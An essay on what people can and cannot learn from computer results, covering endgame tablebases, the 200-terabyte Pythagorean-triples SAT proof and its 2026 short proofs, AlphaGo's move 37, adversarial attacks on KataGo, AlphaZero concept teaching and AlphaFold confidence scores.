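Chess players had known since the eighteenth century that a queen normally beats a rook, but they thought the win was easier than it is. In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne took the queen against Belle, Thompson's chess machine, which used the table to defend. Browne started from a position winnable in 31 moves, but after 45 he saw that he would not win within fifty and conceded a draw. He studied the ending and played again later that month from a different position, this time capturing the rook on the fiftieth move. DavidMMIX points out in *Browne v Belle* that the last sixteen moves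 repeatedly put Belle in *zugzwang*, where a player has to move but would be safer passing.

Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov also failed to win with the queen, though Friedel says they made only a hurried attempt in a press room. Fourteen-year-old Peter Leko failed too while staying at Friedel's house. That night he worked out the strategy in his head while lying in bed in the dark, and the next day he played it flawlessly against the computer. He can't have memorised well over a million results overnight, so he must have found a plan that covered them.

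John Nunn, a grandmaster who wrote three books based on tablebases, set out such a plan in *Secrets of Pawnless Endings*. White drives the black king towards the edge of the board and overcomes the rook's successive defences. White is aiming for a position that François-André Philidor published in 1777, with Black to move. Wherever the rook then goes, White can win it with checks that end in an attack on king and rook at once. If it is White's turn instead, the queen can return to its square in three moves while Black makes only two, which gives the same position with Black to move.

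This explains the final stage well, but the earlier stages are harder. Nunn thought that a player had to learn the way through one of the defences beforehand, although knowing two positions was enough. Some moves in this method take longer to win than the table's best moves but are easier to find. For queen against rook, people have recovered a reliable method and many of the reasons behind it, but not the ability to play perfectly.

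Two bishops against a knight proved more difficult. The tables show that the bishops generally win, though it can take 66 moves to capture the knight or give mate. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling had plausibly but wrongly proposed that the side with the knight could draw by setting up a fortress, a defensive position that the attacker cannot break. A. J. Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied this ending in the 1980s, and researchers then tested how well he played it. He had achieved "at least partial mastery" but could not master the whole ending. Michie and Hayes-Michie chose two bishops against queen for their next study because they expected it to be even less accessible to people.

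Nunn (1993) described more generally what people can get from a tablebase. They can correct published theory, analyse finished games, and look for positions where having to move is a disadvantage for either player, which are often the key to an ending. A few simple endings can be reduced to something a person can memorise, but for others the best one can hope for is rules "of wide though not universal application". In queen and rook against queen and rook, for instance, the player who gives the first check usually wins. Such a rule is useful, but a player who doesn't know why it holds has to look positions up to find the exceptions.

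When seven-piece tables became available, Nunn (2013) used them to check positions with rook and two pawns against rook and pawn from a classic book by Grigory Levenfish and Vasily Smyslov. He found that counter-intuitive ideas were relatively common in this ending and that even expert players had overlooked some of them.

Sometimes an explanation is found later. In 1960 Max Euwe and David Hooper discussed a pawn ending in which whoever moves first wins, and admitted that it was "difficult to say why this should be so". Elkies explained it in *On Numbers and Endgames* using combinatorial game theory, which also covers games like the one with the counters. The theory works by splitting a game into parts that do not affect each other, calculating a value for each and combining the values. However, pieces that can move across the whole board usually prevent such a split. Nobody knows whether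 the 549-move mate has a short explanation.

### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, an early British researcher in artificial intelligence, was interested in these endings because he expected computers to take over more serious work. He and Hayes-Michie wanted programs to store their knowledge in a form that both computers and people could interpret. They thought it dangerous to automate tasks such as air-traffic control or warning of nuclear accidents without such a form. They hoped programs could learn to invent useful concepts from raw tables and then teach those concepts to human experts.

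A tablebase makes no mistakes in the game it covers, but someone who can't follow its play may not notice when the real task is different. For example, a player using a table that ignores the fifty-move rule may pursue a win that the rules no longer allow. Thompson also found that in drawn positions his program did not try to win and would sometimes give away its extra material. This made no difference against a perfect opponent, but a human might well have gone wrong, so a player who understood the position would have kept the queen and waited for a mistake.

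Michie's test for a program was whether people could understand how it worked, which he called fitting within the "human window". *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, explains that a table falls outside the window because an entry gives a move without indicating how it helps to bring about mate. A program that searches every line of play needs little memory but a huge amount of calculation. Between these extremes, an expert can divide the ending into stages, each with its own goal, much as Nunn did, so that the program searches only as far as the next goal. Van Emden and Vellino argue that in an idealised market for computers the cheapest program would lie in this middle region, so using human concepts would save money as well as make the play easier to follow.

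A compact program can still be unintelligible to people. In *Notes on Queen and King vs. Rook and King* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested shrinking tables like Thompson's by storing only positions whose distance from a win was a multiple of, say, four. From any other position, the program would search ahead until it reached a stored one. This saves memory, but a player would not recognise the stored positions as goals. To bring a program within the human window, someone has to find goals that make sense to people, and even Roycroft only partly succeeded in doing so for two bishops against a knight.

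## The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples

A tablebase lists results without reasons, whereas the proof in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) justifies every step but has far too many steps for anyone to read. A *Pythagorean triple* is three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that satisfy a² + b² = c². The proof addresses whether you can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour.

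Colouring the odd numbers red and the even numbers blue doesn't work, because 6, 8 and 10 would all be blue. No triple would be all red, since two odd squares add up to an even number. *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples* (Leng, 2026) reports that Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham had published the question by 1980. Graham later offered $100 for an answer. In 2008 Joshua Cooper and Chris Poirel coloured the numbers up to 1,344 with a custom program that ran for hundreds of hours, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019), and Cooper and Ralph Overstreet later reached 7,664.

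Finding longer colourings could never prove that no colouring works for all the whole numbers. Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that a suitable colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. Any suitable colouring of all the whole numbers would include one of the first 7,825, so the answer to the original question is no.

### Turning colours into logic

They used a *SAT solver*, a program that takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and either finds values that satisfy them all or shows that there are none. (SAT is short for "satisfiability".) Each number gets one variable, which is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple gives two conditions, or *clauses*. One requires at least one of its numbers to be red, and the other requires at least one to be blue. For 3, 4 and 5 the clauses are

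(x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅).

There are 9,472 triples with no number above 7,825, so the problem has 18,944 clauses.

The equation a + b = c gives a problem small enough to solve by hand. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *The Biggest Mathematical Proof Ever* sets it as a puzzle for the numbers 1 to 5, allowing a and b to be equal. Suppose that 1 is red. Then 2 is blue because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 is red because 2 + 2 = 4. Next, 5 is blue because 1 + 4 = 5, and 3 is blue because 1 + 3 = 4. But then 2, 3 and 5 are all blue, and 2 + 3 = 5, so the colouring fails. Starting with 1 blue fails the same way with the colours swapped, so no colouring works for 1 to 5. Colouring 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue works for 1 to 4.

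In this puzzle, the first choice forces all the others. Usually the forced moves run out, and the solver has to pick another number and try both colours. Heule and Kullmann (2017), in *The Science of Brute Force*, illustrate this with the same equation but require a and b to be different. A colouring then exists up to 8 but not up to 9. There are 512 ways to colour nine numbers, but six cases are enough to rule them all out. If 1 is blue, there are three:

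- If 3 is also blue, then 2 and 4 must be red. That makes 6 blue, which makes 7 and 9 red, but 2 + 7 = 9.
- If 3 is red and 5 is blue, then 4 and 6 must be red. That makes 7 and 9 blue, which makes 2 red, but 2 + 4 = 6.
- If 3 and 5 are both red, then 2 and 8 must be blue. That makes 7 and 9 red, which makes 4 and 6 blue, but 2 + 4 = 6.

The other three cases are the same with the colours exchanged.

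### The log and its checker

When a solver finds a colouring, it can print it for anyone to check quickly. A report that no colouring exists could be due to a bug, so the solver also writes a log of each line it derives. In the example, the first case gives the line "1 or 3 is red". A separate program, the *checker*, tests this line by assuming that 1 and 3 are both blue and following the forced colours until they contradict each other. It can then use the line to test later ones. The next line is "1 or 5 is red". If both were blue, the first line would make 3 red, which is the second case in the list. The third line is "1 is red". Three more lines deal with the remaining cases, and the last is a contradiction that no longer depends on any assumption.

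The checker can verify the log without information about why the solver branched on 3 and 5. Choosing branches well takes most of the ingenuity, but a poor choice makes the log longer without making it incorrect.

There are more than 10^2300 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825. Heule and his colleagues first simplified the problem. If a number occurs in only one triple, you can colour it last in whatever way that triple needs, so you can drop the triple. Doing this repeatedly left 7,336 triples. Swapping the colours in a valid colouring gives another valid one, so they could also fix the colour of one number. They chose 2,520 because it occurred in the most triples.

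A program then split the problem into exactly a million cases, each of which fixed the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers. To choose which number to split on, it tried colours for candidate numbers and measured how much each choice narrowed the rest of the problem. It then split each case again, giving billions of smaller cases for a second solver to refute. The team estimated that the computation would take 300,000 processor-hours with the standard rule for choosing numbers. After they adjusted the rule by hand, it took about 35,000, or two days on 800 cores at the University of Texas.

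The log came to almost 200 terabytes. Checking it took another 16,000 processor-hours. The check covered the simplification, the refutation of each of the million cases and the claim that the cases included every colouring. Since the log was too large to share, the team published a 68-gigabyte certificate that records how they had split the problem. Anyone can use it to regenerate the log and check it, which takes about 30,000 processor-hours. The user doesn't have to find a good way to split the problem, but the solver still has to refute every case again.

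### What could still be wrong

The checker is much simpler than the solver, but it could also contain a bug. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, therefore used a checker that had been formally proved correct in Coq. They generated the proof again and converted it to a more detailed form that filled 389 terabytes. Their checker took 12 minutes to confirm that the million cases covered every possibility, and then 2,608 processor-days to confirm that every case fails.

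They noted that this verifies the theorem only if the clauses correctly express the question about Pythagorean triples. These clauses, which serve as the specification, are easy to inspect because the program that writes them has only 19 lines.

Other problems are much harder to put into clauses. Heule and Scheucher used a SAT solver to prove that any 30 points in the plane, with no three in a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. There are infinitely many ways to place 30 points, so they first needed a geometric argument to reduce the problem to finitely many true-or-false variables. A mistake in that argument would have invalidated the proof, even if the solver's log was correct. *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024) gives a formal proof of the reduction in Lean.

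Still larger proofs have followed. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) returned to a + b = c with five colours and proved that 160 is the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured without a solution all in one colour. The proof takes up more than two petabytes, ten times as much as the one about Pythagorean triples, and checking it with a formally verified program took about 36 processor-years. But Issai Schur had proved in the 1910s that the colouring must eventually fail for any number of colours, so the only open question was where. For Pythagorean triples, nobody had known whether the colouring would fail at all.

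### Why 7,825?

The team did learn something about the last step. Once the colour of 2,520 is fixed, 2,304 numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824. Among these, 5,180 and 5,865 are always red, while 625 and 7,800 are always blue. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825².

The first equation requires 7,825 to be blue and the second requires it to be red.

This explains why 7,825 can't be added if you accept the colours of the other four numbers. The reason for those colours lies in the computation, and no one has found a shorter way to state it. Many numbers can still be free to change colour just before 7,825 is added. In one colouring the team found, 1,567 of the numbers that occur in triples up to 7,824 can each be either colour. In an interview for Lamb's *Maths proof smashes size record* (2016), Kullmann acknowledged that the solution gave no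 underlying reason why the colouring was impossible and did not explore whether 7,825 was meaningful.

The log also gives no way to predict what happens in related problems. Heule and Kullmann later studied longer sums of squares with three colours. They found, again by computation, that the colouring first fails at 191 when four squares add up to a fifth, at 121 when five add up to a sixth, and at 102 when six add up to a seventh.

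### Heule and Kullmann's defence of brute force

Heule and Kullmann argue that such results are worth having whether or not people can understand them. One of their reasons is that engineers use SAT solvers to look for faults in computer chips and railway systems. Finding a fault is much like finding a valid colouring, and proving that there are no faults is like proving that every colouring fails. In such cases, they write, "knowledge is more important than understanding, as long as we can trust the answers."

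That is a good reason to develop SAT solvers, and work on Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that includes these colouring problems, has helped improve them. But it doesn't make the number 7,825 valuable in itself. An engineer can immediately use a proof that a railway signal can't fail, but mathematicians have no comparable use for knowing that the colouring becomes impossible at 7,825. Many of them wanted a proof mainly for what it might teach them.

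Heule and Kullmann also reply to mathematicians who regard problems with only very long proofs as uninteresting. They argue that ignoring those problems would leave random holes in our knowledge, and that why a problem has no short proof is itself a deep question. For instance, they ask why it is fairly easy to prove that colourings must fail for a + b = c and apparently so hard for a² + b² = c². They add that people can study the huge proofs. A checker can list the original clauses it needed. When a proof shows that a hardware design meets a safety requirement, this list is often short, which means that the proof did not depend on large parts of the design. They concede that for colouring problems the list is usually long and gives limited insight.

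Heule and Kullmann call a fairly short statement *alien* if it is provable but has only very long proofs. The four-colour theorem is at most "weakly human" in their scheme, because people devised its cases and a machine only checked them. The million cases for Pythagorean triples came from a solver, and no one understands why that way of splitting the problem works so well. Heule and Kullmann expected exact limits such as 7,825 to be alien. They thought even the existence of a limit might be an alien statement, if computing the limit was the only way to prove it.

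The problem might be even harder with three colours. Heule and Kullmann found a way to colour the numbers up to ten million with three colours so that no triple is all one colour. If there is a limit beyond which this becomes impossible, it may be too large for any computer to establish. But nobody had shown that any of these statements lacks a short proof. In 2017 the evidence that they lack one was mainly that no one had found one, although there is also a general argument that some theorems have only long proofs.

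### The two proofs about Erdős's discrepancy problem

In another of Erdős's problems, a proof by ideas had already followed a proof by computer. The problem concerns infinite sequences in which every term is 1 or −1. For any such sequence, one can choose a step d and add the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, stopping at any point. Erdős conjectured in the 1930s that, for every such sequence and every number C, some choice of step and stopping point gives a total whose absolute value exceeds C.

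People had proved this for C = 1, but C = 2 remained open until Konev and Lisitsa used a SAT solver on it in *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture* (2014). The solver found a sequence of 1,160 terms whose totals never exceed 2 and produced a 13-gigabyte proof that no sequence of 1,161 terms has this property. For C = 3, *On the Erdos Discrepancy Problem* (2014) raised the known lower bound from 17,001 to 127,646. Such searches could settle only one value of C at a time.

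Terence Tao's *The Erdos discrepancy problem* (2015) proves the conjecture for every C. Tao reduces the question to one about *multiplicative* sequences, in which the term in position mn is the product of the terms in positions m and n. In these sequences, the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on are the terms from the beginning of the sequence, each multiplied by the term in position d, so it is enough to study the totals for d = 1.

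The sequence 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, … is almost a counterexample. It is multiplicative and its totals never exceed 1, but it contains zeros, which the rules forbid. You can replace the zeros by copying the sequence into its own gaps, so that the third term equals the first, the sixth equals the second, and so on. The new sequence is still multiplicative, but its totals slowly grow. They reach 3 after 13 terms, 4 after 40 and 5 after 121, and eventually pass any limit. Tao showed that a multiplicative sequence with bounded totals would have to resemble a periodic pattern of this general kind, and that the totals of such sequences also pass any limit. He ruled out the other sequences with the entropy decrement argument, a new technique from *The logarithmically averaged Chowla and Elliott conjectures for two-point correlations* (2015).

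Unlike Konev and Lisitsa's log, Tao's proof shows which sequences come closest to being counterexamples and why they fail. It answers a more general question, but it doesn't explain why the limit for C = 2 is 1,160, so it doesn't make the computation redundant. Lamb called Tao's proof a "much more satisfying resolution". Heule and Kullmann objected that the SAT approach was satisfying too, because it is connected to the methods engineers use to verify hardware and software.

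### The short proofs of 2026

Conceptual proofs of the theorem about Pythagorean triples appeared in September 2026. Leng first asked ChatGPT to prove the general conjecture, for any finite number of colours, but it worked for ten hours without success. He then asked for a new proof for two colours, which it found. He rewrote the argument and added detail, with further help from ChatGPT.

Leng's proof works by counting pairs of numbers that have the same colour. With two colours, a triple that is not all one colour has exactly one matching pair out of three. The proof averages over a carefully chosen family of triples and shows that each of the three pairs must match at least half the time, which gives an average of at least one and a half matching pairs per triple. A colouring with no one-coloured triple would have an average of only one, so no such colouring exists.

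The difficult part, which uses earlier work on multiplicative functions, is showing that each pair matches at least half the time. Leng represents the colours by 1 and −1, so the product of two colours is 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. In the limit, the average product for each pair is a squared quantity, which can't be negative.

The argument doesn't settle the question for three colours. Each pair would then have to match at least a third of the time, so triples would have at least one matching pair on average. A triple that isn't all one colour can have one matching pair, so there is no contradiction. Someone who understands the proof can see why it doesn't extend to three colours, which no one could learn from the 200-terabyte log.

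Days later, Wesley's *An elementary proof of the 2-regularity of Pythagorean triples* (2026) gave a seven-page proof that needs neither a long computation nor difficult analysis. Xiao (2026) writes in *Pythagorean pairs in boxes of prime powers* that the proof uses linear algebra and counting, and that the question for three or more colours is still open.

Heule and Kullmann's suggestion that the two-colour theorem might have no human-sized proof therefore turned out to be wrong after nine years. They had also predicted that the exact limit would probably remain alien even if someone found a short proof that a limit exists. That prediction has held so far, since Leng's proof shows that the colouring must fail somewhere but doesn't identify where, and the figure of 7,825 still depends on the 2016 computation.

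Some exact limits have readable proofs. *A 33-polynomial proof of a three-color Rado number formula* (2026) gives a formula for where three-colourings first fail in an infinite family of equations, one for each whole number k from 3 upwards. The proof uses polynomials in k instead of particular numbers, so a single argument covers the whole family. A SAT solver completes the argument in a fraction of a second, and a person can follow another version with 62 cases. The paper also shows that all the longest colourings share a rigid structure, which gives a further proof that they can't be extended. This approach depends on the limits following a pattern as k changes, and nobody has found a family of problems with a formula that gives 7,825 as one of its values.

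## Moves by Go and chess programs that experts could not explain

A tablebase covers every position in an ending, but nobody can build one for a full game of Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions, or for chess from the opening. Programs nevertheless play both games better than any person, and some of their moves have baffled experts. The main evidence that those moves are good is that the programs nearly always win.

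### How the programs choose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo, built by the Google-owned company DeepMind, combines a search with two neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting millions of numbers. According to Google DeepMind, the *policy network* proposes the next move and the *value network* predicts the winner. AlphaGo learned first from thousands of games between experts and then by playing against versions of itself. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and learned each game by playing against itself.

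The search tries out one sequence of moves after another. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimated result of the sequences already tried after that move, and P is the probability the policy network gave the move beforehand. N counts the visits to the position, n counts the visits to the move, and c is a constant. When a sequence reaches a new position, the program estimates who is winning there and updates the averages. In the end it usually plays the move it has tried most often.

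The second part of the sum raises the score of moves the program has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and the program has visited a position 10,000 times. A move with a P of one-half that it has tried 5,000 times gets 0.5 × 100 / 5,001, or about 0.01. A move with a P of 1 in 10,000 that it has never tried gets 0.0001 × 100 / 1, which is also 0.01. If the unlikely move then turns out well, its Q rises and the program tries it more often.

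A user who reads the sequences afterwards can often get some idea of the plan. But the sequences don't prove that the move is good, because most stop long before the end of the game, at positions whose value is also only an estimate, and they leave out many of the opponent's possible replies.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players traditionally avoided such moves because they let the opponent take too much territory along the side. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that almost all the commentators agreed no human would play it. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) reports that they called it "beautiful" and "creative" once they had got over the shock. Lee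 took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. He later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, and that this move had changed his mind.

DeepMind's engineers found that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. The policy network had learned from human games how people tend to play, so this estimate did not measure how good the move was. According to Goethe-Institut's *Machine learning*, AlphaGo rated Lee's move 78 in the fourth game as equally improbable. That move decided the only game he won.

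Winning the second game doesn't prove that move 37 was good. AlphaGo won three other games without it, so the program might well have won this one with a more ordinary move. Players can now analyze the position with stronger programs, but the evidence for trusting that analysis is again mostly that the programs win. Even so, in 2023 a team that included DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis wrote that people still discussed the move as an example of knowledge that only machines have.

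### What a record of wins can show

AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). The grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen said he had always wondered what it would be like if a superior species landed on Earth and showed people how it played chess, and that he now felt he knew (quoted in LLRX's *1500 Years Versus 4 Hours*, 2025).

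A record like this can verify a claim about the program's general strength. If AlphaZero had a 3 per cent chance of losing each game, it would get through 100 games unbeaten only about one time in twenty. So it very probably loses fewer than 3 per cent of games against the same version of Stockfish under the same conditions. The match is much weaker evidence about any particular move.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes *superhuman* play, which beats people or other strong opponents, from *perfect* play, which finds a best move in every legal position. Only an exact solver can establish perfect play. In chess, that means a tablebase or a proof that every line leads to mate. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, failed to find after searching 60 million positions. Leela gave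 the move it ranked highest a 5.9 per cent chance of winning. Its search had concentrated on the wrong moves, partly because the network initially rated them more highly.

A puzzle composer has to work hard to create such a position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that is harder to dismiss as a curiosity, by KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, called an *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played many games against KataGo and could use a copy of KataGo's network to predict its replies.

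When KataGo played without search, the first adversary tricked it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After closing that loophole, the team trained a second adversary that won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games.

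The adversary is weak enough at Go that amateurs beat it. It lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones with a large ring, and then it surrounds the ring from outside. A connected group of stones is captured when it has no empty points next to it. A human player would see the ring running out of space and rescue it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before it lost the ring.

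Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

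People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before. The program is still very likely to beat anyone who tries to play well in the usual way. But such opponents seldom create these rings, so KataGo's wins against them gave little evidence of how it would handle one.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, set a small share of its training games to start from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 per cent of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing a ring.

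Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. One was Wu's, with more training. For another, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to resist the latest adversary and a new adversary learned to beat it. They also built a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way KataGo's network processes the board. For each defence they trained new adversaries, which again won by capturing rings:

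| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

They also found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating a position. The trick won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

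The defences did make attacks require more computation. One new adversary won 81 per cent of games against the program trained in nine rounds when that program used 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues concluded that defending against any one known attack takes little computation, but none of their defences withstood a newly trained one. They thought a fully robust program might need a much wider range of attacks in training, or a different kind of training. Since changing the network had not helped, they suspected that self-play caused the weakness. A program that plays only against its equal may never learn what happens to these rings.

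Training on some rings did not reliably teach KataGo to handle others, even though the new rings looked much like the old ones to people and were no harder for them to deal with. Someone who knows why a ring is in danger can apply the reason to rings of any size and shape, and can explain it to a beginner in a few minutes. In this one respect, amateurs understand Go better than a program that would easily beat them in an ordinary game.

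### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess players have studied AlphaZero's games and worked out some of its habits, such as advancing the pawns at the edges of the board. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that many human concepts can be read from the numbers inside its network, although it was trained without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people did not already have.

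The researchers began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with weaker sequences it had also considered. AlphaZero's network turns every position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that v · z was at least as large at each step of the preferred sequence as at the same step of a weaker one. If AlphaZero chose the sequence because it increased something, such as the activity of the pieces, v might represent that quality. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

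This produced many candidates, some of which applied to only one position or repeated what people already knew. To test whether a concept could be taught, the team trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested that version on other positions. They kept only concepts for which the earlier version had rarely chosen the right moves before this training, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of them. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

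The grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part in the final test. Each tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and tried a new set based on the same concepts. The percentages in the 2023 preprint correspond to increases from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5 puzzles out of 12 for three players, and from 6 to 7 out of 16 for the fourth.

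In total, 13 of 52 answers were correct before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. One player accounted for almost half the gain. No comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so the second set may just have been easier. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and a proof of concept. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and nobody had proved that those moves were best.

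The grandmasters' comments are more informative than the scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5 and retreated to e3 only after Black attacked it by moving a pawn to h6. That pawn move weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. If the pawn has not moved, the same sacrifice loses. After studying the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever and explained that the pawn on h6 also gave White's own pawns something to attack. This player had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and solved two of four afterwards.

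Another grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in the first round but missed important parts of the plan behind it, then got a related puzzle wrong in the last round. Grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their last-round notes but chose a different one, which counted as a mistake. Scores therefore did not always match players' understanding. The explanation about the pawn is better evidence of understanding because it gives a reason for the move and identifies what the plan depends on.

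### Understanding and imitation among Go professionals

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger group, analyzing more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice, which involved generating 58 billion alternative game patterns. Professionals began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

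TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who trains with such programs, disputes even the improvement, arguing in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the same data suggest only a minimal effect on how well people play. If the improvement is real, it could still be partly imitation. A player who memorises the openings a program plays most often will score better when a similar program rates the moves. Some of those moves will also count as new because no human had played them before.

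The timing of players' improvement is one piece of evidence that they did more than imitate the programs. According to the essayist Henrik Karlsson, Shin and two co-authors claim that Leela Zero, a free program from 2017, helped players because it showed the reasoning behind its moves, which AlphaGo did not. Players could already copy AlphaGo's moves from its published games, so if Leela Zero made the difference, they probably gained something from seeing the alternative moves and how the program rated them. A strong amateur who replied to Karlsson said that top players explore variations and relate them to similar positions they know, rather than just copying the program's moves.

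The professionals Michelle Kim interviewed for *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* were less confident. One top player said that learning from a program meant developing "a gut feeling" more than reasoning through each move. Another interviewee said that the best players had not yet deduced general principles behind the programs' moves. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after his defeat, compared copying these moves to using an answer key. A gut feeling may still help a player in a new position, but it is hard to teach, and it gives the player no way to know when to distrust it.

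In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone advantage and no program to consult. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), he spends more than ten hours a day with Go programs and chooses their top move 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent. In the first game, the third move surprised him so much that he felt all his preparation was wasted. He made no clear mistakes in the opening, but his lead slowly shrank, and KataGo took advantage of a small slip on move 90. He won the other two games, the last by 11.5 points, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. Even with two extra stones, he could hardly have won them with memorised openings alone, so he had probably learned something from the programs that he could use in positions he had never studied.

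## Scientific predictions from models that offer no theory

The evidence that a Go program plays well is mostly the games it has won. Scientists can test a model of proteins or the weather more directly, by comparing each prediction with a measurement. But they also want to use such models where nobody has measured anything yet, and a model without a theory gives no reason to expect it to still work there.

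### What AlphaFold predicts

Proteins are chains of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common types. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids determines the shape, but biologists had tried for half a century to understand how, without success, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shape from the order.

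The user enters the sequence of amino acids. The program then finds and aligns similar sequences from other organisms, and it can also use the known shapes of related proteins, called *templates*. *Starting at Go* explains that the other sequences help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, even if they are far apart along the chain. If one becomes larger in some species, for example, its neighbour may have to become smaller for the two to fit. Two positions that vary together are therefore probably close in space. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* describes AlphaFold 2 as a network with two main parts. One works out these relationships, and the other turns them into a three-dimensional model, which is fed back into the network to be refined.

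AlphaFold gives a position for each atom and a confidence score, called pLDDT, for each amino acid. LDDT measures how well the distances between nearby atoms in a model match those in the measured structure. Users normally have no measured structure, so AlphaFold predicts the LDDT, on a scale from 0 to 100. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill write in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025) that a score above 70 generally means that the backbone of the chain is right, and that a structure scoring above 90 very probably agrees closely with experiment. The score is useful, but it isn't an independent check, because AlphaFold produces both the score and the structure.

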